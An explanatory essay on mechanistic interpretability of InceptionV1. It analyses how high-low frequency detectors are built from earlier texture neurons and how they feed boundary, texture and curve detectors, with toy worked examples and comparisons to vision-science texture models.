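People are good at seeing clusters, including clusters that are not there. To check that the two groups were real, Schubert and colleagues applied a one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation to the weights of six detectors. Let W now be a table with one row for each position in each detector's filter and one column for each channel of conv2d2. With nine positions per detector, it has 54 rows and 192 columns. The factorisation looks for two much smaller tables whose product is close to it:

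W ≈ SC, with C ≥ 0.

Here C has two rows, each a weighted group of channels. S has two columns, which give the strength of each group at every position in every filter. The entries of C, the channel factors, cannot be negative. The entries of S, the spatial factors, can have either sign, because a group may excite a detector from one position and inhibit it from another. Algorithms for this factorization usually adjust S and C in turn to reduce the squared difference between W and SC.

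The invented weights below, for a filter with only two positions and four input channels, show how it works.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. The first has channel weights 2, 1, 0, 0 and a spatial factor of +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The second has channel weights 0, 0, 2, 1 and a spatial factor of −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

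The method is also called semi-non-negative matrix factorisation and has since been used in language models. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies it to activations instead of weights.

In InceptionV1, the factorisation recovered a group of high-frequency neurons (the HF-factor) and a group of low-frequency neurons (the LF-factor). Schubert and colleagues also factorised the expanded weights from conv2d1, one layer further back, and again found one group of each kind. These weights are more approximate because calculating them means ignoring the ReLU of conv2d2 as well. A neuron in conv2d2 can add up the responses of conv2d1's complex Gabor neurons over a 3×3 neighbourhood, and so respond to a texture instead of a single stripe.

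| Factor | Earlier layer | Five largest channel weights |
|---|---|---|
| HF-factor | conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| LF-factor | conv2d2 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| HF-factor | conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| LF-factor | conv2d1 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

Only weights within the same row of the table can be compared, because doubling a row of C and halving the matching column of S leaves the product unchanged. The numbers therefore don't show that high frequencies matter twice as much as low ones. In both layers, the weights are more even in the LF-factor than in the HF-factor. The LF-factor's fifth weight from conv2d2 is 77% of its first, compared with 59% for the HF-factor. No single neuron dominates either factor, so neither can be reduced to one neuron.

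The spatial factors are near mirror images. Where the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it by about as much, and the reverse holds on the other side. The factorisation gives two mirrored factors partly because it requires C to be non-negative. In the invented table, a single pattern of channel weights (2, 1, −2, −1) could replace both groups if C allowed negative numbers, but the requirement splits this pattern into its positive and negative halves. The factorisation does show that one contrast between channels, used in different spatial arrangements, accounts for much of the wiring of the whole family. Other evidence is needed to show that this contrast is between fine and smooth.

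*Visualizing Weights* lists among the drawbacks of factorising that a factor can mix unrelated things and does not line up with the network's activation functions. The second drawback applies here because each channel in the HF-factor goes through its own ReLU, but the factor as a whole does not. Neither article reports how much of the variation in the detectors' weights the two factors capture, so we can't tell from them how much of the wiring the factors leave out.

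### What the two factors respond to

Feature visualization works for a weighted group of neurons as well as for a single one. For the HF-factor it produced a generic fine texture, and for the LF-factor a generic smooth pattern. But the fine texture might only show that the group prefers that particular texture, not that it responds to high frequencies in general.

Schubert and colleagues therefore measured how both factors responded to artificial patterns. They gave each image a single frequency, since the factors should not need an edge, and varied the frequency and rotation. Averaged over all rotations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. Rotation had only a small effect, which may come from the patterns themselves. The researchers made them from two sets of cosine waves at right angles, so the patterns change a little as they turn.

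This result matters more than the visualizations for choosing between the two designs. The second design needs inputs without a preferred direction, and the measurements show that the groups come close to this, though individual neurons within a group may still prefer one. For example, if one neuron responds to fine vertical stripes and another to fine horizontal ones, their sum can respond to both.

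The published curves show that the two factors respond most strongly to opposite ends of the tested frequency range, but they do not give a cut-off in cycles per pixel for what counts as high frequency. They give wavelength only as a fraction of the test image's width, from the full width down to a tenth of it. On an image 224 pixels wide, the shortest wave would be about 22 pixels long, which is more than the 19-pixel window of a neuron in conv2d2. On a smaller image, it would be shorter.

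### A toy detector

A toy detector, with invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together. It has only a left and a right side, and on each side it receives a fine-texture response H and a smooth-area response L. Its weights are +1 for H and −1 for L on the left, and −1 for H and +1 for L on the right. The constant is zero, so the output is

ReLU( H_left − L_left − H_right + L_right ).

| Image | H and L on the left | H and L on the right | Sum | Output |
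|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fine everywhere | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth everywhere | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Fine at the top, smooth at the bottom | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere, with half the contrast on the right | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

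Fine texture alone does not activate the detector, because the two sides cancel. The mirrored image gives −1.6, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the detector responds to only one polarity. Turning the image by 90 degrees also gives zero, since each side then contains equal amounts of both textures. The response would fall gradually as the image turned from its orientation in the first row to that in the fifth, much as it does in the tuning curves of the real neurons. Rearranging the same plus and minus signs gives a detector for another direction.

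Dropping both L terms would leave H_left − H_right, which is 0.8 for the first image and still zero for the uniform ones. So the toy detector would still work without its smooth-area inputs, but they double its response to a true frequency contrast.

In the last row, the detector wrongly responds to a change in texture strength alone. The frequency is the same on both sides, yet the response is a quarter of that for the first image. A real detector with a negative constant could suppress such weak responses. Schubert and colleagues did not vary the contrast of their gratings, so whether the fifteen neurons do this would need to be measured.

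### Inputs that fit less well

Some of the wiring does not fit the two-factor scheme neatly. The neuron conv2d2 181 already responds to different textures on different sides of its window, so it is the kind of input that the first design would use. Schubert and colleagues reason that if it played that role for mixed3a 70, its weights to that neuron should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the filter, where the two textures would meet. Instead, the weights are arranged like those of the high-frequency group, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggest that conv2d2 181 may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies.

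This favours the second design, since an oriented input was available and the detector seems to use it as an ordinary texture detector. But the slight positive bias would also fit a small contribution from the first design. This is one connection, and a handful of other neurons in conv2d2 have similar spatial structure. The evidence supports the second design as the main one but doesn't rule out some contribution from oriented inputs.

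The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, as does its member conv2d2 123, so colour alone might affect the detector's output. If a flat green area raised H by 0.1 on the left side of the toy detector, and nothing else differed between the sides, the output would be 0.1 without any texture in the image. The effect in the real neurons may be just as small. Showing the HF-factor plain coloured patches would measure it.

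Schubert and colleagues also accept that their two factors may look so crisp partly because of the network's architecture. The squeeze to 96 mixtures, followed by a 3×3 convolution, has nearly the same form as SC, since the array A groups the channels and the array B arranges the groups in space.

The bottleneck cannot be the reason why two factors are enough. It reduces the channels to 96 mixtures, which allows up to 96 independent patterns of channel weights. The table for six detectors has only 54 rows, so the bottleneck does not restrict the number of patterns they could use. It could still make the groups look tidier, because detectors that use the same mixture have exactly the same proportions of the channels in it, whereas separate weights would vary a little between detectors. Similar factors also appear in networks without this bottleneck, so the basic design does not seem to depend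 on it.

### An older model of texture edges

Vision scientists had arrived at much the same design decades earlier, while trying to explain how people see the border between two textures. Landy and Graham, in *Visual Perception of Texture*, give the example of zebras standing in front of one another. The animals don't differ in colour or average brightness, and in places black meets black along the border, but people still see a continuous outline.

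The usual explanation is the filter-rectify-filter model. A first set of filters responds to small pieces of texture, a non-linear step such as rectification removes the negative values, and a second, larger filter finds where the result changes. Texture researchers applied the model to so many new findings that it acquired the nickname "back pocket model". The middle step is essential. If F₁ and F₂ are the two filters, I is the image and ∗ stands for convolution, then

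F₂ ∗ (F₁ ∗ I) = (F₂ ∗ F₁) ∗ I,

so without the non-linearity the two filters are equivalent to one.

*Preattentive texture discrimination with early vision mechanisms* (Malik and Perona, 1990) applies 96 filters to an image and separates the positive and negative parts of each filter's response, R, which gives 192 channels. The positive part is max(R, 0), the same operation as a ReLU. The same filter with its weights reversed, followed by a ReLU, would give the negative part, and the first layer of InceptionV1 has many such pairs of filters.

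They also showed that rectifying once is not always enough. People easily distinguish a texture of bright bars from one of dark bars. But if a filter's weights add up to zero, the positive and negative parts of its response have the same average over a texture with the same mean brightness as its background, so averaging each part over a region erases the difference. They therefore added a second non-linear step, in which strong responses suppress weaker ones nearby. Wide filters then measured how steeply each channel changed across the image. The model closely reproduced people's ranking of seven texture pairs by how easy they were to tell apart. InceptionV1 has no stage built for this purpose, but it has several ReLUs and max-pooling steps between the pixels and mixed3a.

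*Texture segregation and orientation gradient* (Landy and Bergen, 1991) describes a model with a closer parallel to the opposition between the HF-factor and the LF-factor, although it compares orientations rather than frequencies. The model squares and averages the outputs of four oriented filters, then subtracts the horizontal response from the vertical one and one diagonal response from the other. It divides each difference by the total response of all four filters, so that a change of contrast alone has less effect. The toy detector lacks this step. Finally, the model applies a Sobel filter at the stage where the detectors' weights have their 1, 2, 1 pattern.

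Two people were worse at recognising a textured shape when the two orientations were more alike and when one blended into the other over a greater distance. The model matched these declines reasonably well, with only the amount of added noise adjusted to fit. Landy and Bergen report that simpler versions of the model did not fit.

These parallels make the proposed wiring more credible, because this kind of design can find texture edges and the network did not need an unusual method to do so. They are weaker evidence that InceptionV1 and human vision share a mechanism. Almost any system that finds texture edges by filtering an image needs a non-linear step between two rounds of filtering, so some resemblance was likely.

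The 1990 and 1991 models measure the size of a texture change regardless of which side has more of a given texture, but a high-low frequency detector responds only when the high frequencies are on a particular side. A neuron that responds to both arrangements therefore has to combine two detectors of opposite polarity in a later layer.

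## How do boundary detectors use frequency contrast?

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors feed into the next layer, mixed3b, and affect the rest of the network only through it. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, an active detector excites a mixed3b neuron where its weight to that neuron is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative.

### Eight of the twenty most strongly connected neurons

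Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. For a neuron j, this is

N_j = √( Σ_k Σ_d W[j, k, d]² ),

where k runs over the detectors and d over the positions in the filter. Of the twenty neurons with the largest norms, eight take part in boundary detection of some sort. They include object boundary detectors, double boundary detectors and a few that the researchers call miscellaneous.

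The L2 norm measures the overall size of a set of weights. It squares each weight, so inhibition counts as much as excitation, and a few large weights count more than many small ones with the same total. A neuron with a single weight of 3 has the same norm as a neuron with nine weights of 1, although the nine weights add up to three times as much. The norm doesn't depend on where in the filter the weights lie, or on how often the detectors fire in real photographs. A neuron with large weights from everything in mixed3a would also rank high, even without any special connection to frequency contrast.

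Eight boundary detectors out of twenty is probably more than chance would give. For chance to give eight on average, boundary detectors would have to make up 40% of mixed3b, or 192 of its 480 neurons. Their true share is probably much lower, because the layer also contains neurons for curves, fur, heads, colours and textures. But the count alone doesn't establish Schubert and colleagues' claim that boundary detectors are "by far the primary downstream contribution". Twelve of the twenty neurons do something else, and the researchers decided for themselves which neurons to class as boundary detectors. The wiring of individual neurons is better evidence of what the frequency contrast is for.

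### The wiring of mixed3b 345

The neuron mixed3b 345 responds to vertical boundaries. Schubert and colleagues list four kinds of input that excite it: high-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and line-end detectors. Object boundary detectors in general receive some of their strongest weights from lower-level edge detectors, so frequency contrast supplements the evidence from edges.

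Each input is a clue that one surface ends and another begins. Two objects often differ in brightness, colour or focus. Line endings are useful because a nearer object hides part of what is behind it. For example, the slats of a fence appear to stop where a person stands in front of them, and their visible ends trace the person's outline.

High-low frequency detectors that respond to a change of frequency across a vertical line have positive weights to neuron 345, and these weights form a vertical stripe in its filter. Each detector responds to a short piece of contrast, and the stripe adds up several pieces that lie one above another. A blurred patch with a ragged outline might strongly excite one of these detectors, but it would rarely excite a whole column of them.

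The maximum length of such a column depends on the neuron's branch, which can be identified from its number. The first 128 neurons of mixed3b come from the 1×1 branch, the next 192 from the 3×3 branch, the next 96 from the 5×5 branch and the last 64 from the pooling branch. Counting from zero, neuron 345 belongs to the 5×5 branch, so its column can cover up to five positions, 8 pixels apart. Since each high-low frequency detector has a window of at most 43 pixels, neuron 345 can receive frequency contrast from an area up to 43 + 4 × 8 = 75 pixels across, about a third of the width of the input image. On the hummingbird's outline, this area might include most of the back of the head instead of a few feathers.

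### Four boundary detectors compared

Schubert and colleagues compare neuron 345 with three other object boundary detectors, mixed3b 376, 368 and 151. They group the high-low frequency detectors by orientation and ignore polarity, so a detector for fine texture on the left of a vertical line is in the same group as one for fine texture on the right. Within each group, the weights to a given boundary detector are very similar. The boundary detectors differ in how the positive and negative weights are arranged in the filter, which contributes to the overall shape of the boundary that each neuron prefers.

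Different arrangements of the same high-low frequency detectors help to produce detectors for different boundaries, much as different arrangements of the same two groups of texture neurons produce detectors for different directions in the step from conv2d2 to mixed3a. This description assumes that each of the four neurons has a single function, which is doubtful for neuron 376 because a sparse autoencoder in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* split it into separate features.

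The similar weights within each group are also not fully independent. The 5×5 branch first combines the 256 channels of mixed3a into 32 mixtures, which all 96 of its neurons share. If one mixture contains two opposite detectors in equal amounts, every neuron that uses it will have equal weights from both, at every position. Neurons 345, 368 and 376 are all in this branch, so they may agree partly because they share these mixtures. Neuron 151 is a separate example because it belongs to the 3×3 branch, which has its own mixtures.

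### Why both polarities excite the same neuron

High-low frequency detectors of both polarities strongly excite neuron 345, so it can respond to a boundary whichever side the texture is on. For example, the blurred background beside a hummingbird's head switches sides depending on whether the bird faces left or right. A neuron that responded only when the texture was on the left would miss one of these two boundaries.

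The toy detector from the previous section shows why the network needs two layers for this. All its numbers are invented. For an image with fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right, its sum was 1.6. A mirrored detector, with every weight reversed, has a sum of −1.6 for the same image. If a later neuron added the two sums before the ReLU, it would get

ReLU( 1.6 + (−1.6) ) = 0,

and if it added them after the ReLU, it would get

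ReLU( 1.6 ) + ReLU( −1.6 ) = 1.6 + 0 = 1.6.

Swapping the two sides of the image gives 0 + 1.6, which is the same total. In general, for any sum s,

ReLU( s ) + ReLU( −s ) = |s|,

so the later neuron receives the size of the contrast without its direction. The complex Gabor neurons in conv2d1 do the same with pairs of opposite edge filters.

Neuron 345 could not get this result directly from conv2d2, because the weights for the two polarities would cancel. This explains why the network has a family of directional detectors even though some of the most important neurons they feed respond about equally to either direction.

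Adding the polarities discards information about which side is sharp. Other neurons may use that information, since the sharp side in a photograph is often the object to be classified. Entezari and Bair suggest that the similar units they found in AlexNet help to locate the object as well as its outline. They also describe a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to a blurred background surrounded by sharp forms and is suppressed by sharp objects surrounded by blur. A unit that added both polarities equally could not distinguish these two images. They infer that the unit combines earlier blur-boundary units, but they base this on its responses, not its weights. Even so, the unit gives some support to the qualification by Schubert and colleagues, who write that later features "oftentimes", rather than always, appear to ignore polarity.

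### How inhibition helps to detect a continuous surface

Mixed3b 314 is a double boundary detector, which we can picture as a neuron for two boundaries close together, such as the two sides of a twig. Schubert and colleagues use it to show what negative weights contribute. High-low frequency detectors strongly excite neuron 314 where its preferred pattern has a boundary at the matching angle, and strongly inhibit it where a boundary would break up something that should be continuous. As with neuron 345, these weights depend on the angle of the contrast but little on its polarity.

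In an invented example, a neuron adds the frequency contrast along the left side of a twig to the contrast along the right side, then subtracts any contrast that runs across the twig. Each term already combines both polarities, so it is at most 1.6.

| Image | Left side | Right side | Across | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp twig through the whole window | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| A twig that ends halfway down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

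The negative weight reduces the response to the broken twig from 1.6, half the response to the whole one, to zero. The neuron doesn't need a separate detector for continuity, because the sum stays the same when there is no contrast across the twig.

The absence of frequency contrast is weaker evidence than its presence. Two twigs end to end, both in focus, would produce little frequency contrast where they meet, so the sum would be close to that for a single twig. An edge or colour detector with similar negative weights could pick up the join if the twigs differed in brightness or colour, but nothing in a small window would separate twigs that matched in every respect.

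### Adding up the cues

The toy can now become a boundary detector. Let F be the combined output of the two mirrored frequency-contrast detectors, E the response to a brightness edge and C the response to a colour contrast, and leave line endings aside. Give each a weight of 1 and let the neuron have a constant of −1.8, which acts as a threshold:

output = ReLU( F + E + C − 1.8 ).

These numbers are also invented. E and C are 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent.

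| Scene | F | E | C | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bird in front of a blurred garden | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sharp bird with the garden's average colour, but darker | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smooth red cup in front of a smooth blue wall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shadow across a plain wall | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Printed dots beside an even grey | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
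| White sheet on a white sheet | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |

The neuron activates when any two of the cues are present, but not for one alone. It therefore doesn't respond to the shadow, which would activate an edge detector, or to the dots, which would activate a high-low frequency detector. However, it misses the boundary between the two white sheets, and it would wrongly respond to a red stripe painted on the blue wall exactly as it does to the cup.

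The threshold determines whether one cue is enough to activate the neuron. With a constant of −0.5 instead of −1.8, any one cue would activate it, and the shadow would give 0.5. Schubert and colleagues show which inputs excite neuron 345 but not how it responds to each one alone. A strong edge may well be enough in the real neuron, since edges supply some of the strongest weights. Showing it a pure edge, a pure colour contrast and a pure frequency contrast, then each pair, would settle this. So far, the account of the neuron is based on its weights, without an experiment that removes one of the inputs.

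The brightness and frequency-contrast cues may also overlap, because a sharp brightness edge itself contains high frequencies. If the edge lies towards the left of a high-low frequency detector's window and the rest of the window is smooth, the detector may respond to the edge as a narrow strip of texture. A mirrored detector could do the same on the other side of the edge. Neuron 345 would then add both responses to the input it already receives from edge detectors, so it would count the same edge more than once.

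### A boundary detector designed by hand

Martin and colleagues built a boundary detector from much the same cues sixteen years before the Circuits project described these neurons. At every pixel, their program placed a small disc on the image, cut it in half at each of eight angles and compared the two halves separately for brightness, colour and texture. On images of 240 by 160 pixels, the disc's radius was about 3 pixels for brightness and 6 for colour and texture.

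For texture, the program applies 13 filters to the image: six pairs of oriented filters and one that compares a centre with its surround. It sorts the pixels into a few dozen types according to their 13 responses, and counts how often each type occurs in each half of the disc. If g_i and h_i are the shares of type i in the two halves, the difference between them is

χ²(g, h) = ½ Σ_i (g_i − h_i)² / (g_i + h_i).

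Suppose there are only two types, fine and smooth. If the left half is 80% fine and the right half is 20% fine, the difference is ½ (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.36. Swapping the halves also gives 0.36, because squaring removes the sign of each difference. The formula is insensitive to polarity by design, whereas InceptionV1 needs two sets of detectors and a ReLU to get the same effect.

The program then combines the three differences using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. With each difference measured in units of its own standard deviation, the fitted sum was

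z = 0.31 × brightness + 0.53 × colour + 0.44 × texture − 3.08,

and the probability of a boundary is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A brightness difference of 3 units with no other cue gives a probability of about 10%. If all three differences are 3 units, it is about 68%. Apart from the last step, this has the same form as the toy neuron: positive weights on several cues, and a negative constant that a single cue rarely overcomes.

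Martin and colleagues found that logistic regression, which combines cues in a weighted sum, performed about as well as several more flexible classifiers, including decision trees and support vector machines. They had hoped to find that one cue should change how much another counts, a kind of rule the flexible classifiers could learn. For example, a good detector might discount a brightness edge with no change of texture across it, because that edge may well lie inside a textured area. Given these results, a neuron like 345 may lose little by adding up its cues.

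The texture measure also responded to brightness edges, often more strongly on each side of an edge than on the edge itself, so the program detected the same boundary twice. An added step merges the two peaks. If high-low frequency detectors respond to edges in the same way, the weights of mixed3b would have to correct for the double response, and nobody has reported whether they do.

The two systems differ in which texture changes they detect. The 2004 program compares the whole mix of filter responses, so it can find the border between vertical and horizontal stripes of the same width. A high-low frequency detector compares only fine texture with smooth areas, so it would respond little to that border. Neuron 345 has to detect it from other inputs, including line endings.

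Martin and colleagues chose the cues themselves and fitted the weights to outlines that people had drawn, whereas InceptionV1 learned only from photographs labelled with the names of the objects in them. InceptionV1 still developed neurons that combine similar cues, which is good evidence that boundaries help in recognising objects but doesn't show how well these neurons find boundaries. Detectors of this kind can't find some boundaries. In one test photograph, people agreed on the top edge of a man's shoulder although nothing in the pixels marked it, and Martin and colleagues concluded that finding such a boundary takes knowledge of the object.

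### Reading boundaries out of classification networks

Computer-vision researchers used features from classification networks to find boundaries years before anyone traced the connections of a neuron like 345. *DeepEdge* (2014) took candidate points from the Canny edge detector and passed the patch around each one through a network trained to classify objects. The network's second convolutional layer seemed to encode coherent edges, and its third responded to typical object shapes.

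Hwang and Liu (2015), in *Pixel-wise Deep Learning for Contour Detection*, measured how useful each layer of AlexNet was for detecting contours. They trained a linear classifier to predict human-drawn outlines from the network's features at each pixel. The scores below are F-scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of detected boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries that are detected.

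| AlexNet layers used | F-score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 0.699 |
| 3 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 0.654 |
| 5 | 0.604 |
| All five | 0.741 |

The second layer performed best of any single layer, and Entezari and Bair later found their 36 blur-boundary units there. Those units may have contributed to the result, but they make up only 14% of the layer, and the classifier could use all of it. Later layers are also at a disadvantage in this test because each of their units covers more of the image and so locates an outline less precisely.

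Bertasius, Shi and Torresani, in *High-for-Low and Low-for-High*, seem to contradict this result. They trained a small network to predict boundaries from the features of all sixteen convolutional layers of VGG, another classifier, whose weights they left unchanged. When they replaced the small network with a linear model to see which features mattered most, many of the linear model's largest weights were on features from the deepest layers. They concluded that knowledge of objects is useful for finding boundaries.

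The two findings are compatible. Bertasius and colleagues tested only points that an edge detector had already selected, so the detector had already used much of the local evidence. Their model then had to identify which edges belonged to objects, and deeper layers should be better at that. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the feature it multiplies, so comparing weights across layers is risky. Hwang and Liu got their best score from all five layers together, so the other layers add information that the second lacks.

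Retraining the network for the task works even better. *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* adapted VGG to produce an edge map at several depths and trained the whole network on hand-drawn outlines. It scored 0.790, while people's outlines score about 0.80 when compared with one another. But the retraining changed the features, so the result is weaker evidence of what a classifier learns by itself.

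### Is boundary detection what the earlier neurons are for?

Olah and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors as one of several heuristics for finding object boundaries, especially against an out-of-focus background. The Circuits researchers later suggested thinking of boundary detectors as the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors. They reasoned that training creates a feature only if later layers can use it, so we can ask which later features led training to create it.

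The mathematics of training gives this idea a definite meaning. To adjust the weights of mixed3a, the training procedure calculates how the classification error E would change if the output of detector k at position p rose slightly. Ignoring the ReLU in the squeeze, this is

∂E/∂y_k(p) = Σ_j Σ_d W[j, k, d] δ_j(p − d),

where j runs over the neurons of mixed3b and δ_j is the change in error for a small rise in the sum that neuron j computes before its own ReLU. The training signal therefore reaches a high-low frequency detector through the neurons that use it, in proportion to their weights. If boundary detectors have many of the largest weights, a good deal of the signal probably comes through them, and this is the best argument for the "goal" description.

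The argument has a gap because the published weights come from the finished network. High-low frequency detectors might have formed early in training for some other purpose, with boundary detectors coming to rely on them later. The formula also contains δ_j, which is zero whenever neuron j is inactive, so a neuron that seldom fires sends back little signal even if its weights are large. Saved copies of a network from different stages of training would show which family appeared first. A stronger test would be to train a new network with the connections between the two families held at zero and see whether high-low frequency detectors still form, but this would require identifying both families as they develop.

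Boundary detection is only an intermediate step, since training rewards only correct class names. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) gives an idea of what happens to boundaries in later layers, though in a different kind of network, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. Sanghavi trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict which patches contained a boundary. Its average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.456 before the first layer to 0.833 at layer 5 of 12, then fell to 0.617 at the last. With random weights, the score at the last layer was 0.593, so a linear classifier could read hardly any of the learned boundary information there.

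This fits the view that a classifier finds boundaries as an intermediate step. It doesn't show that the transformer uses them, because information can be present in a layer without affecting the final answer, and depth is the only information whose removal Sanghavi tested. Schubert and colleagues report that in InceptionV1, frequency contrast continues to help with boundaries and continuous surfaces in mixed4a and later layers, as part of detectors for more complex shapes.

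"Goal" also suggests a single purpose, but the formula has a term for every neuron in mixed3b. Twelve of the top twenty neurons do not detect boundaries, and they have large weights too, so they would have shaped the high-low frequency detectors along with the eight that do.

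## How do these neurons contribute to curve, shape and texture detectors?

High-low frequency detectors also feed neurons in mixed3b that do not detect boundaries. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists detectors for bumps, divots, and line-like and curve-like shapes, as well as at least one centre-surround neuron, one pattern neuron and one texture neuron. The Circuits researchers use "divot" to mean a sharp curve that sticks out.

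A neuron that detects bumps or divots in an outline can use the same high-low frequency detectors as a boundary neuron, with the positive weights along a bent path instead of a straight one. For example, if a tuft of feathers sticks out of the hummingbird's head, the outline bulges there, but the feathers are still sharp and the garden behind them is still blurred.

Olah and colleagues, in their article on equivariance, trace a circuit from colour-contrast neurons to line detectors. Neurons that respond to a change of colour across a horizontal line, whatever the two colours are, excite the line detector, and neurons that respond to a change of colour along the line inhibit it. Frequency contrast could feed detectors for line-like shapes in the same way. The double boundary neuron mixed3b 314 has weights of this kind from the high-low frequency detectors.

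A family name such as "divot" might be only a convenient label. To see whether such families would form again, Olah and colleagues trained another network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The network was untuned and classified images very badly, but its version of mixed3b still developed curve, boundary, divot and fur-parting families. The forced copies explain why there were families, but not why one of them detects divots. However, the same people recognised the families in both networks, so the result still depends on their judgement.

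### The texture neuron 276 and the hourglass neuron 365

Mixed3b 276 is a centre-surround texture detector, which compares the texture in the middle of its window with the texture around it. High-low frequency detectors contribute strongly to it, but Schubert and colleagues report that it also relies heavily on certain centre-surround and texture neurons.

Directional colour-contrast neurons can also produce a neuron without a direction. In one circuit that Olah and colleagues describe, green-purple contrast neurons at different angles combine into two detectors, one for green surrounded by purple and one for purple surrounded by green. The weights form the same pattern as those that build the high-low frequency detectors, with inputs and outputs swapped.

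Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of four of the toy frequency-contrast detectors, each of which gives 1.6 for its preferred image. The detectors sit to the left, right, top and bottom of the centre, with their high-frequency sides facing inwards. A disc of fine texture on a smooth ground excites all four, for a total of 6.4. A single straight boundary excites only one, for 1.6, and a smooth disc on a textured ground excites none. If the neuron added both polarities at every position, as the boundary neuron mixed3b 345 does, both discs would give 6.4 and its output would not distinguish them.

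Polarity may therefore matter to neuron 276. But its texture and centre-surround inputs could already indicate which texture is inside, in which case the frequency-contrast inputs would only need to mark the rim. Comparing its weights from detectors of opposite polarity at each position would distinguish these two possibilities.

Mixed3b 365 responds to an hourglass shape. Schubert and colleagues name it as another strong target of frequency contrast. They note that their example neurons also have other inputs, but they do not list those for 365. *Zoom In* includes hourglass shapes, along with circles, spirals and S-curves, among the things that neurons detect using curves, so 365 probably also takes input from the smaller curve detectors of mixed3a. Its number places it in the 5×5 branch, like the boundary neuron 345, so it can receive frequency contrast from an area up to 75 pixels across,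 which is wide enough to cover both sides of a narrow waist.

### Mixed4a and beyond

In layers after mixed3b, frequency contrast contributes to more complex shapes, but Schubert and colleagues do not trace it to particular neurons in those layers. *Curve Detectors* describes those shapes in more detail. Mixed4a builds spiral detectors and more boundary detectors, and is the first layer with neurons for three-dimensional geometry.

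The neuron mixed4a 406 at first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Frequency contrast could help detect a sharp rim against a blurred background, but nobody has reported how much of that signal reaches neuron 406.

### Which curve detectors could receive frequency contrast?

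The curve detectors in mixed3a cannot be made out of high-low frequency detectors, though the phrase "curve-like shapes" could suggest that they are. Both kinds of detector are in the same layer, and neurons in one layer do not feed one another.

Olah and colleagues found that the ten curve detectors examined most closely in the Circuits articles depend primarily on earlier curve detectors and line detectors, with a "long tail" of smaller connections to other features. These ten are in mixed3b, one layer after the high-low frequency detectors, so they could receive input from them, but any such input probably belongs to that tail. Curves and frequency contrasts are better thought of as two products of the same early layers, and mixed3b neurons such as the hourglass detector combine them.

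### From Gabor filters to an arc

Rohin Shah summarised the curve circuit in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. In his account, Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into detectors for cleaner lines and small curves, which in turn combine into the full curve detectors. At each step, the earlier neuron has positive weights wherever its orientation matches the tangent of the larger shape.

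The full detectors respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Through mixed3a neurons with a 43-pixel window, a detector in the 5×5 branch sees an area up to 75 pixels wide, so it can cover an arc of about

2 × arcsin(37.5 / 60) ≈ 77°,

or just over a fifth of the circle. Over that distance the middle of the arc rises only about 13 pixels above its ends, which is less than two steps of the 8-pixel grid on which mixed3a neurons report. At each end, though, the arc tilts by 39 degrees from the horizontal. Tilt is therefore the better cue for telling a curve from a straight line, and this helps to explain why the circuit consists of oriented pieces.

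A toy version with invented numbers has three positions. The neuron detects arches, so it gives a weight of +1 to a rising stroke on the left, a level stroke in the middle and a falling stroke on the right. It gives −1 to a falling stroke on the left and a rising stroke on the right, which belong to a bowl, the opposite curve. Its constant is −1.

| Image | Left | Middle | Right | Sum with constant | Output |
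|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak made of two straight lines | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level straight line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The real neurons respond in roughly this order. *Curve Detectors* reports that mixed3b 379 activates most strongly on good curves at its preferred orientation. Straight lines and images without arcs usually leave its pre-ReLU sum near zero, and curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation produce the most negative sums. When the researchers tested it on corners and gradually rounded them off, its strongest response rose with each step.

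The real circuit is built mostly from small curve detectors instead of strokes. Excitation from the matching orientation and inhibition from the opposite one both run all along the arc. Olah and colleagues often found that a small detector whose orientation is slightly off has stronger positive weights towards the end of the arc that it matches better.

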